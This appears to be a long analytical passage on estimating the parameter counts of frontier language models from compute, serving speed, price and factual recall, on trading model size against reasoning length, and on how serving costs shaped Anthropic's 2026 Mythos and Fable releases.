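A developer that trained a model on 32,000 H100s for three months in early 2024 could have used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The best balance for that much compute would have been a model with 530 billion active parameters and 4.2 trillion in total. That is three times the size that H100 servers could serve at 80 tokens per second, so serving hardware limited model size more than training compute did that year. For a 2026 model trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the formula gives about 1.3 trillion active parameters and 10 trillion in total, well below the GB200 ceiling at rated speeds. Training compute is now the tighter limit, unless real memory speeds are as low as Epoch AI's corrections imply.

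If the 2026 model in this calculation is Claude Mythos 5, then Mythos 5 has about 10 trillion parameters. That figure is conjecture, because Anthropic hasn't published the model's size or training compute, and the calculation assumes both the compute and the share of active parameters. The price can't confirm the figure either. At the rack costs from the previous section, running a million input tokens through 1.3 trillion active parameters costs about 44 cents, far below the $10 that Anthropic charged for Fable 5. A model several times larger could still be profitable at that price.

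### Disputed assumptions

The estimate depends most on the share of parameters that are active. The large open models described earlier activate 3% to 5% of their parameters, not an eighth. If Anthropic activated one in thirty, the best balance would be about 240 tokens per active parameter, and the same training compute would give 950 billion active and 28 trillion total parameters, nearly triple the estimate for Mythos 5. The argument for a larger active share is that Chinese developers activate so few parameters because they are short of computing power for training and serving. A model of a given total size performs better with more active parameters, so a company with Anthropic's resources could plausibly activate a larger share, but no public evidence confirms that Anthropic does.

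The ratio of text to parameters is also uncertain. The Farseer scaling law, a newer formula for how performance depends on model size and data, implies that the best ratio rises with training compute, which would make the largest models smaller than the estimate above. If the ratio were 240 with one parameter in eight active, the 2026 model would have 7.6 trillion parameters in total. But the Farseer experiments went up to only 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 400,000 times less than the assumed training compute of the 2026 model. Assuming a constant ratio is also an extrapolation, and neither assumption is based on data from models of this size.

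The calculation keeps each layer's experts within one scale-up system because links between Nvidia racks are, according to Pope, about eight times slower than links inside them. But DeepSeek spread the experts of its V3 model across many servers, and a developer could exceed the hardware ceiling by doing the same across racks. This would add a delay at every layer, making it hard to keep a very large model fast. The ceiling is also less reliable for models run on Google's chips, since Google has long linked far more chips together than Nvidia has, according to Pope. Anthropic uses both Google's and Nvidia's chips, so an analyst should check which hardware Google or Anthropic runs its models on before applying the Nvidia figures to either company.

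The projected jump from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028 also looks extreme. Much of the increase comes from assuming that the share of active parameters falls from one in eight to one in thirty. Training compute would grow only 15-fold, and developers might not have enough new text to make full use of it. The projection therefore implies a much smaller gain in ability than the 24-fold increase in size suggests.

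### Working backwards from speed and price

The method also works in reverse, since a fast, cheap service suggests a small model. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used this reasoning to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modelled the cost and speed of GPT-4 and scaled-down versions on H200 chips rented at $3 an hour. To exceed 100 tokens per second comfortably, a model had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, so GPT-4o would have had about 200 billion, give or take a factor of two. The same approach suggested about 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

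Frontier models grew roughly ten-thousandfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then shrank. Erdil attributed this shrinkage mainly to demand, because a developer that serves a model to millions of people saves money by training a smaller one on more text. Distillation also helped smaller models keep up, and reasoning made fast, cheap tokens more valuable. Developers had also learned that their earlier models were too large for the amount of text used to train them.

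Erdil expected model sizes to start growing again, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Growth did resume, at least among open models. Llama 3.1, among the largest of them in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. The growth may have come later than Erdil expected, since Patel said in April 2026 that models significantly larger than GPT-4 had appeared only in the previous six months. Erdil also gave a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years, a period that hasn't ended.

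Estimating a model's size from its speed can give an upper limit far above the real size. The fastest GPU provider serves Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion parameters, at about 146 tokens per second. If it used a full GB200 rack and got three tokens per pass, each pass would take 20.5 milliseconds, long enough to read 11.8 terabytes. That would be enough for 24 trillion parameters. A high speed can rule out a very large model on given hardware, but it can't show that the model is near the limit. Erdil's estimate was tighter because it compared models from the same company and used their prices, though it still required a guess about OpenAI's margin.

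### Working backwards from what a model remembers

Reasoning can't recover facts that a model never stored, so the number of obscure facts a model can recall gives some indication of its size, whatever hardware it runs on. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on about 1,300 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the work of little-known researchers. Across 93 open models with known sizes, the score rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in total parameters. Li used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

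GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to a central estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters. Li's 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, a factor of ten. Each percentage point in the score moves the central estimate by about 16%, so the estimate is sensitive to small decisions about scoring.

The method's estimates depend heavily on how answers are scored. Li's first version, in April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, then found that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This raised small models' scores, because they guess wrongly more often. They also found that 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Li replied that other reasonable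 scoring choices gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version removed the penalty for wrong answers, which had caused much of the problem.

The revised method still underestimates the size of models that decline to answer. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters without reasoning and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals. The calibration also includes very few models with a trillion parameters or more. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion, could now add a useful data point.

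In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) estimates only a lower bound on a model's size. The test gives the model fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and measures how often it predicts the next word. For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound never exceeded the true size, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of it.

| Model | From price and speed (Erdil) | From facts (Li), with 90% interval | Lower bound from famous texts (Nikolić) |
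|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200 billion | about 390 billion (120 billion to 1.3 trillion) | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 1.1 trillion (334 billion to 3.4 trillion) | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.6 trillion with reasoning (503 billion to 5.1 trillion) | 433 billion |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2 trillion) | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1 trillion) | – |

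The GPT-4o figure in Li's column comes from applying the fitted relationship to the model's score of 65.4%. The three estimates for GPT-4o are compatible, but the same relationship gives about 620 billion parameters for the original GPT-4, a third of its reported size. GPT-4 may have learned fewer facts per parameter than newer models, or the reported size may be wrong.

### What an analyst can do with the estimates

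These methods can reject claims that are wrong by a large factor. For example, both Li's interval and the much lower one from Sturb and LawrenceC would count against a claim that GPT-5.5 had 100 billion parameters. The methods can't rank models of similar size, and Li's intervals for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 overlap almost completely. Li's interval for Fable 5 just includes the 10 trillion parameters conjectured for Mythos 5, which is the same model, but it also includes 2 trillion.

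These estimates may not settle even a simple practical question, such as whether someone who stole GPT-5.5's weights could run them on a single H100 server, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. At half a byte per parameter, a model at the low end of Li's interval would need 750 gigabytes and wouldn't fit, while one at the low end of the interval from Sturb and LawrenceC would need 128 gigabytes and fit easily. A regulator whose decision depends on the answer would have to get the parameter count from OpenAI.

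## Comparing a bigger model with longer reasoning

A developer that wants better answers can train a bigger model, train a model of the same size on more text, or let the model write more reasoning tokens before it answers. A bigger model costs more both to train and to run. Training on more text raises only the cost of training, while longer reasoning raises only the cost of each answer. The cheapest choice therefore depends on how many answers the developer expects the model to produce.

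### Adding up a model's lifetime computing

Of the 6 FLOP per parameter that training takes for each token, two go on predicting the token and four on working out how to adjust the parameters. Running the finished model takes only the first two, so:

Lifetime computing = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens processed in use

For a mixture-of-experts model, this formula counts only the active parameters. The tokens processed in use include the user's input, the reasoning and the answer. Use takes more total compute than training once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens for customers as it was trained on.

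In 2022, DeepMind researchers estimated that the best use of a given amount of training compute is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained with it. Meta's later work suggests about twice as many tokens. The rule leaves out the compute used to run the model after training, which *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds. A smaller model trained on more text can match a bigger one, and it then uses less compute for every token it processes.

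In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer reaches the same quality with 17% less compute across training and use. The breakdown below, in units of 10^22 FLOP, is calculated from the formula and the reported saving.

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
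|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Use | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Total | 10.0 | 8.3 |

After about 600 billion tokens of use, running the smaller model has saved more than its extra training required. With heavier use, the best model is smaller still. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice by this calculation is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%.

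To see how far this can go, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Quality kept improving up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter for the smallest model, and up to 1,000 for the larger models trained that far. But the gains at these extremes were smaller than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs predicts, so the calculation probably overstates how small a model the developer should train. The developer also has to guess demand before training starts.

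The formula leaves out attention, which takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) includes it by adding 2 × layers × attention width × text length to the FLOP for each token. The simple formula therefore underestimates the compute needed for long documents or long reasoning.

### Models are still shrinking relative to the training optimum

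More recent data suggest that developers do train smaller models than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and that the gap is growing. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, divided each model's parameter count by the Chinchilla optimum for its training compute. The ratio fell by 42% a year, halving about every 15 months. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposes an international halt to the development of superintelligence, enforced partly through limits on training compute.

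Models can still grow in absolute terms. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to five-fold a year. The Chinchilla-optimal size grows with roughly the square root of compute, so it slightly more than doubles each year. A model at 0.58 of this year's optimal size is therefore still about 20% bigger than last year's optimal size.

Part of the trend may also be unrelated to saving on inference. The analysis counts only the active parameters of mixture-of-experts models but compares them with an optimum for dense models. If a mixture-of-experts model needs three times as much text per active parameter, as the experiments behind the size estimates suggest, its optimal active size for the same training compute is smaller by a factor of √3. Switching to that design would by itself lower the ratio to 0.58, as much as a year of the trend.

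Repeated sampling gives developers another reason to train small models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fixed one compute budget for training and another for answering, then looked for the best combination of model size, amount of training text and number of attempts. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters got 50% right, against 27% for one with 455 million trained with the same compute. The smaller model saw about 12 times as much text and could make 27 attempts with the compute the larger one needed for two.

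That result depends on counting a question as solved if any attempt is right. It applies to tasks where the right attempt can be identified, such as coding with tests, but not to writing essays or giving medical opinions. All the models also had fewer than a billion parameters, and the advantage of small models narrowed somewhat after Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned them.

### The exchange rate between training and reasoning

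The usual rule of thumb for trading training compute against inference compute comes from an Epoch AI report, *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023). It estimates that a developer can save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more compute for inference. Forethought cites the same report for the claim that ten times the inference compute is often equivalent to three to ten times the pre-training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the trade to extend much further when answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, so that a million times the inference compute could replace a thousand times the training compute.

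Reasoning models didn't exist when they wrote. Ruiloba Portilla tested the rule on newer models, using scores and token counts published by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The method has three steps:

- Sort the models into bands by training compute, each spanning about a factor of three.
- Within each band, sort the runs by how many tokens they used, and average the ten best scores at each level.
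- Draw a curve for each band and read off how many tokens it takes to reach a given score.

The main example is GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but 1.6 million is only 14 times 111,300, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both 1.2 and 1.4 fit the older rule of thumb, so the error doesn't change the conclusion, but it would nearly double the estimated inference cost of the smaller model.

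The dataset lists the total output tokens for each model on each benchmark, so the token counts cover a whole run of the test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If each question was asked once, the models with less training used about 8,080 tokens per question and the others used 560. The methodology doesn't specify how many times the company asks each question. *First-step Evaluation Report*, a replication that follows the company's method, asked each one five times, which would reduce the averages to about 1,620 and 112 tokens per answer. But 112 tokens, or about 80 words, seems short for a model that gets 70% of these questions right, so the higher figures are more plausible.

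The exchange rate of 1.2 is very uncertain. Because the bands are wide, the two groups could differ in training compute by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 32, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute. The curves also join different models, so they don't show what happens when one model reasons for longer. Newer models tend to have both more training compute and better training methods, and the comparison counts the gains from both as gains from compute.

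A score of 70% is also far below the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. A model with a tenth of Astra's training compute may not be able to reach that score by writing 14 times as many tokens.

### Where longer reasoning stops helping

Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns from longer reasoning on all four benchmarks, and in every half-year of model releases with enough data. Past some number of tokens, the best scores levelled off or fell. On most of the benchmarks, that number has risen over time, so newer models can make use of longer reasoning. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens shows no consistent trend.

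These plateaus have the same weakness as the exchange rate. A weak model that produces long outputs will use many tokens and score badly, which bends the curve down even if no single model gets worse by reasoning longer. The analysis also covers only single attempts. OpenAI's o1 was still improving on the AIME exam when it chose among 1,000 answers per problem, so more inference may still help after longer reasoning stops helping.

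A cleaner comparison uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took nine times as much training compute and scored higher on every benchmark at every number of tokens. Comparing low and high reasoning effort shows how much each model gains from thinking longer. On SciCode, which tests programming for scientific problems, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer support, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that longer reasoning widens the larger model's lead on harder and longer tasks but narrows it on easier ones.

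The pattern is plausible, but each slope rests on two points, and dividing one slope by another magnifies the errors in both. It also isn't clear that size is the cause. The larger model has only 1.4 times as many active parameters as the smaller one (5.1 billion versus 3.6 billion). By the formula for training compute, it must therefore have processed over six times as many tokens to account for the ninefold gap in compute. Its advantage could come from the longer training, from having more total parameters (117 billion versus 21 billion), or from both.

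The larger gpt-oss model looks like the better choice for developers with enough memory to run it. It requires only about 40% more arithmetic per token, excluding attention, and needs fewer tokens to reach the same score.

### When the training saving runs out

The GPQA example can show how to find a break-even point. A developer could train a model with 10^25 FLOP that answers in 560 tokens, or save 9 × 10^24 FLOP by training a lesser one that needs 8,080 tokens. The saving lasts until the extra inference has used it up:

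Break-even number of questions = training compute saved ÷ (FLOP per question in the smaller model − FLOP per question in the larger model)

The FLOP per question are 2 × active parameters × tokens. The size of the models in either group is unknown, but the ratio used in the earlier size estimates, 120 training tokens per active parameter, implies 118 billion active parameters for the larger model and 37 billion for the smaller. The larger model then needs 236 billion FLOP per token and the smaller one 75 billion. Multiplying by the tokens used per question gives 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP per question for the larger model and 6.0 × 10^14 for the smaller. The smaller model therefore uses about a third as much compute per token but 4.5 times as much per question. After 19 billion questions, this extra compute cancels out the compute saved by training the smaller model.

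The answer depends heavily on how the developer saves the training compute.

| Way of saving 90% of the training compute | Active parameters | FLOP per question, relative to the larger model | Break-even (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, a tenth of the text | 118 billion | 14 times | 5 billion |
| Smaller size and less text in proportion | 37 billion | 4.5 times | 19 billion |
| A tenth of the size, same text | 12 billion | 1.4 times | 155 billion |

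If Artificial Analysis asked each question five times, all three break-even points are five times higher.

A service that answers a billion questions a day would reach 19 billion questions in less than three weeks, so it should train the larger model. A company that answers a million a day would take 52 years. Very long reasoning therefore suits a model with few users, such as one that a developer keeps for its own researchers.

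Heavy use favours the larger model here but favoured the smaller one in the example from Sardana and colleagues. Their smaller model made up for its size with more training, so its answers were no longer than the bigger model's. In the GPQA example, the smaller model has had less training and needs longer answers to compensate. In both cases, a developer with many users should spend more on training to make each answer cheaper. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* predicted that bigger models would return, because a smarter model that needs fewer reasoning tokens eventually costs less to serve.

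Falling prices have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to ten-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at a third of the cost. A developer pays for training now but for most of the inference later, when it's cheaper. If the cost falls five-fold a year and use stays constant, all future inference will cost about as much as seven and a half months of inference at today's prices. In this simple model, if a saving on training could pay for longer reasoning for more than seven and a half months at today's prices, it could pay for it indefinitely.

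Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running Artificial Analysis' main set of tests fell much faster, by a median of 73-fold a year. Other ways of averaging the same data gave 27-fold and 32,000-fold, so the slower estimate is safer to base decisions on.

### How memory and waiting time change the answer

The break-even calculation counts only the arithmetic that depends on parameters. The chips also reread the growing KV cache for every new token, so the total amount read from the cache grows with the square of the answer's length. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier comparisons made small models look too good because they left out these reads.

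In the GPQA example, the smaller model writes 14 times as many tokens and so reads about 200 times as much cache, if each token takes up the same space in both models. Kimi K2.6, with 32 billion active parameters, stores 35 kilobytes of cache per token. At that rate, a model writing 8,080 tokens reads 1.1 terabytes. A GB200 rack would need about 2 milliseconds to read that much at its rated speed, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for the parameter arithmetic. The cache hardly matters for the larger model's short answers. If the developer counts the time the rack spends waiting for memory as lost computing time, the break-even falls from 19 billion questions to about 7 billion.

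Shrinking a model also does little to shrink its cache. In the Qwen3 family of open models, doubling the parameters increases the cache by only 18% on average. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens but only 1.2 gigabytes for its weights. The 32-billion-parameter model needs 8 gigabytes of cache for the same number of tokens.

Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on AIME problems, counting both arithmetic and memory reads as computing. Up to about 14 billion parameters, using extra computing for a bigger model improved results more than using it for longer reasoning. Above that size, longer reasoning was the better use. In a second family of models, the threshold was 7 billion. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025), which compares ways to use a fixed amount of memory, puts it at about 8 billion. Current frontier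 models are almost certainly far larger, so the finding matters most to people hoping to get frontier performance from a small open model on a few chips.

The threshold also depends on the cache's design. *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025) proposes easing the same bottleneck by compressing the cache, so that a model can write longer chains of reasoning, or more of them, for the same cost. A developer that shrinks its cache as far as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro has a stronger incentive to choose longer reasoning, and an exchange rate measured on older models will overstate the cost of that reasoning.

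Long reasoning also keeps the user waiting. At Kimi's speed of about 35 tokens per second, 560 tokens take 16 seconds and 8,080 take almost four minutes. Even if the smaller model generated tokens twice as fast, the user would wait nearly two minutes. That delay may be acceptable for a research question, but not for a customer on the phone.

Running several shorter attempts in parallel avoids both problems. Ten parallel chains of 10,000 tokens require about a tenth as much cache reading as one chain of 100,000 tokens and take a tenth as long to write, but the developer needs a reliable way to choose among the ten answers.

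### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

Training and inference costs overlap in the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. The model writes several attempts at each task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model then writes a new set of attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the old attempts soon lose their value because the model that wrote them has changed.

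Writing these attempts, known as rollouts, takes most of the training time. Gholipour and colleagues measured this share in their own training runs and surveyed others' results. *RollPacker* (2025) and *History Rhymes* (2025), two papers on speeding up reinforcement learning, report their own measurements.

| Source | Type of training | Share of time spent on rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Ordinary outputs | 49% |
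| Gholipour and colleagues | Long reasoning | 58% |
| *RollPacker* | Answers scored by a language model | 71% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |

Based on arithmetic alone, rollouts should take about a quarter of the time, since generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. They take much longer because they consist mainly of decode, and *SortedRL* (2026) attributes their slowness to limited memory bandwidth, which also slows decode in ordinary use. Some chips also sit idle while the longest attempt in a batch finishes. Developers can reduce this idle time by updating the model before all the attempts are finished, but then the model learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself.

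A model that is slow and expensive to serve is therefore slow and expensive to improve, even if the developer never sells it. The hardware limits on a commercial model's size also apply to an unsold one, although the developer can accept slower tokens because no user is waiting.

More reinforcement learning is also a poor substitute for longer reasoning, according to the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord compared two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI agrees that inference often gives the better return on tasks a model can already solve, but doubts the 10,000 figure because the charts have few points and no numbers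 on their horizontal axes, and because methods have improved since. Reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve tasks that no amount of reasoning would have let it solve before. Even then, much of the benefit comes from teaching the model to make good use of longer outputs, and the developer has to pay for those longer outputs with every answer.

### A test case: GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its first model since GPT-4 to rely on a much larger pre-training run. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates GPT-4's pre-training compute at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5's at ten times as much. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 15 and 10 times the price of the GPT-4o version then used in ChatGPT. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced it would withdraw the model.

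The essay extrapolated from eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected from its training compute, or better, so the training run hadn't failed. But o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much per token, beat it on some benchmarks. For the same money, a customer could buy about 50 times as many tokens from o3-mini and use them on tasks where reasoning helps.

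The lifetime formula gives an idea of how much computing wide use of GPT-4.5 would have taken. GPT-4 reportedly had 280 billion active parameters. If OpenAI increased the model's size and its training text by the same factor, GPT-4.5 had about 890 billion active parameters and needed 1.8 trillion FLOP per token. Serving 140 trillion tokens would then have taken as much computing as training the model. A billion requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would reach that total in less than five months.

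OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. That fits the comparison between size and reasoning, but inference cost may not be the reason. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives two other reasons. The first is that post-training had become a much better use of compute. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let them get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. As an illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match what previously took $200 million and $2 million.

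The second reason is time. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more training data and more experiments, which are slow on a big model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

Epoch AI considers lower inference costs another likely reason, but says it is unclear how much they mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it into a smaller one. But to distil a large reasoning model, OpenAI would first have had to train it with reinforcement learning, which involves slow rollouts. The cost of inference during training may therefore have kept GPT-5 small, even if the cost of serving customers played no part.

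Inference also competed with training for chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Training GPT-5 with 10^27 FLOP, as the pattern of earlier GPT releases implied, would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. The article cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's computing went to inference. The company could hardly have done such a training run without cutting back on its service or its experiments.

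The GPT-5 case is therefore consistent with the method but doesn't confirm it. An analyst who compared only the costs of size and reasoning would have correctly predicted a smaller model, but possibly for the wrong reason.

Epoch AI also made a forecast that could help distinguish between the explanations. It expected the savings from post-training to run out within about a year, and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but its training compute doesn't appear to be public, so the forecast remains unchecked. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, about a quarter of what GPT-4.5 cost, but GPT-6 could still be the larger model because newer racks make large models so much cheaper to serve.

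## Predicting whether and how a model will be released

Serving cost limits who a developer can offer a model to and on what terms. A developer can't sell a model to everyone at a price many people would pay if meeting the demand would take more chips than it has. But a restricted release saves chips whatever the reason for it, so the restriction alone doesn't show that the model was too expensive to release widely. Anthropic's 2026 releases help separate the possible reasons, because prices, capacity and safeguards mostly changed at different times.

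### Six forms of release

| Form | Cost conditions that favour it | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| General sale | Enough chips for the busiest hour, and enough users to fill the batches | Ordinary plans include the model without a separate limit |
| Sale at a high price | A high cost per task, but some customers gain more than that from each task | The price is a multiple of the next model's, and the developer recommends the cheaper one for most work |
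| Rationed access | Requests pay for themselves, but peak demand exceeds the supply of chips | Usage caps, credits, temporary access, rewards for off-peak use |
| Access for vetted users | None needed, though fewer users also need fewer chips | Users must apply, and may pay the same price as the public |
| A distilled smaller model | Heavy demand from customers who won't pay for the large model | A cheaper model soon nearly matches the large one, except on factual recall |
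| Internal use only | Few users, and valuable work that justifies long reasoning | Leaks, staff accounts, results that no released model can reproduce |

A company can release one model in several forms. Anthropic sells its November 2026 model to the public as Fable 5.2, to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.2, and, at double the price, to customers who want faster output.

Distillation is the hardest form to recognise from outside. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, just above Fable 5's 60, and cost $2.03 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. It was worse than Fable 5 at recalling facts and made more things up. A model distilled from Fable 5 would fit this pattern, but so would any smaller model with better post-training. Anthropic disclosed only that the training data included text generated by other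 models.

### How many machines each form takes

The number of chips a release needs depends mainly on how many tokens the model processes for its users. The conjectured 2026 model from the size estimates has 10 trillion total parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active. A GB200 rack running this model at 65% of the rack's rated arithmetic speed would need about 5.6 seconds to process a million new input tokens.

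As an example of heavy use, Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23.5 million per person per day. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and in *Project Glasswing*, its announcement of the programme, it promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. With 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, the full $100 million would buy about 3.3 trillion input tokens.

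| Release | Tokens per day | GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing credits, spent over six months | 18 billion | 1 |
| 5,000 of the developer's own staff, at Meta's rate | 118 billion | 8 |
| 5 million subscribers, at Meta's rate | 118 trillion | 7,600 |

These counts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. They treat every token as new input, which leaves out the decode work but also the savings from caching. Most subscribers also use far less than a Meta employee. The gap between the second and third rows would remain even with errors that large.

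The 7,600 racks in the last row have the arithmetic speed of about 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of a million H100s or more at the end of 2025, some of which it needed for research and training. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second data centre, for up to $15 billion a year.

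Inference costs do little to stop a large developer from using even a very big model internally or offering it to a few dozen partners. They matter much more when the developer considers opening the model to millions of subscribers who pay a flat fee.

### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input and output price | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 | 11 outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
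| 9 June | Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | General sale, with temporary access for subscribers |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 | Vetted organisations |
| 20 July | Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | Permanent access for subscribers on higher-priced plans |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | $10 / $50 | Fable on general sale, Mythos for vetted organisations |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Fable on general sale, Mythos for vetted organisations |

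The price per token fell by 68% between April and November, but the April price may be a poor guide to cost. Anthropic was charging invited partners who had free credits, so the price may have served mainly to discourage them from wasting scarce tokens. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that even Fable 5, at 40% of the April price, cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

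At the June launch, Anthropic said it had limited Mythos Preview in April because it didn't yet have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. It mentioned capacity only when explaining the limits on subscribers. Customers who paid by the token had full access to Fable 5 from the first day, whereas subscribers were due to lose their included access on 23 June. A company short of chips would be expected to limit subscribers first, because a flat fee gives them no reason to use less.

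Neither reason can be tested against the June release, because the 60% price cut and the new safeguards arrived on the same day. The leaked March draft described Mythos as very expensive to serve and promised a more efficient version before general release. Anthropic may have needed both the lower cost and the safeguards.

From 20 July, Max and Team Premium subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their usage limits, while those on the cheaper Pro and Team Standard plans still needed credits. The announcement quoted in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) mentions neither a price cut nor new safeguards. Willison attributes the change to competition, especially from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. He also wonders whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up chips. If so, access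 widened because Anthropic reallocated chips, and the shortage continued.

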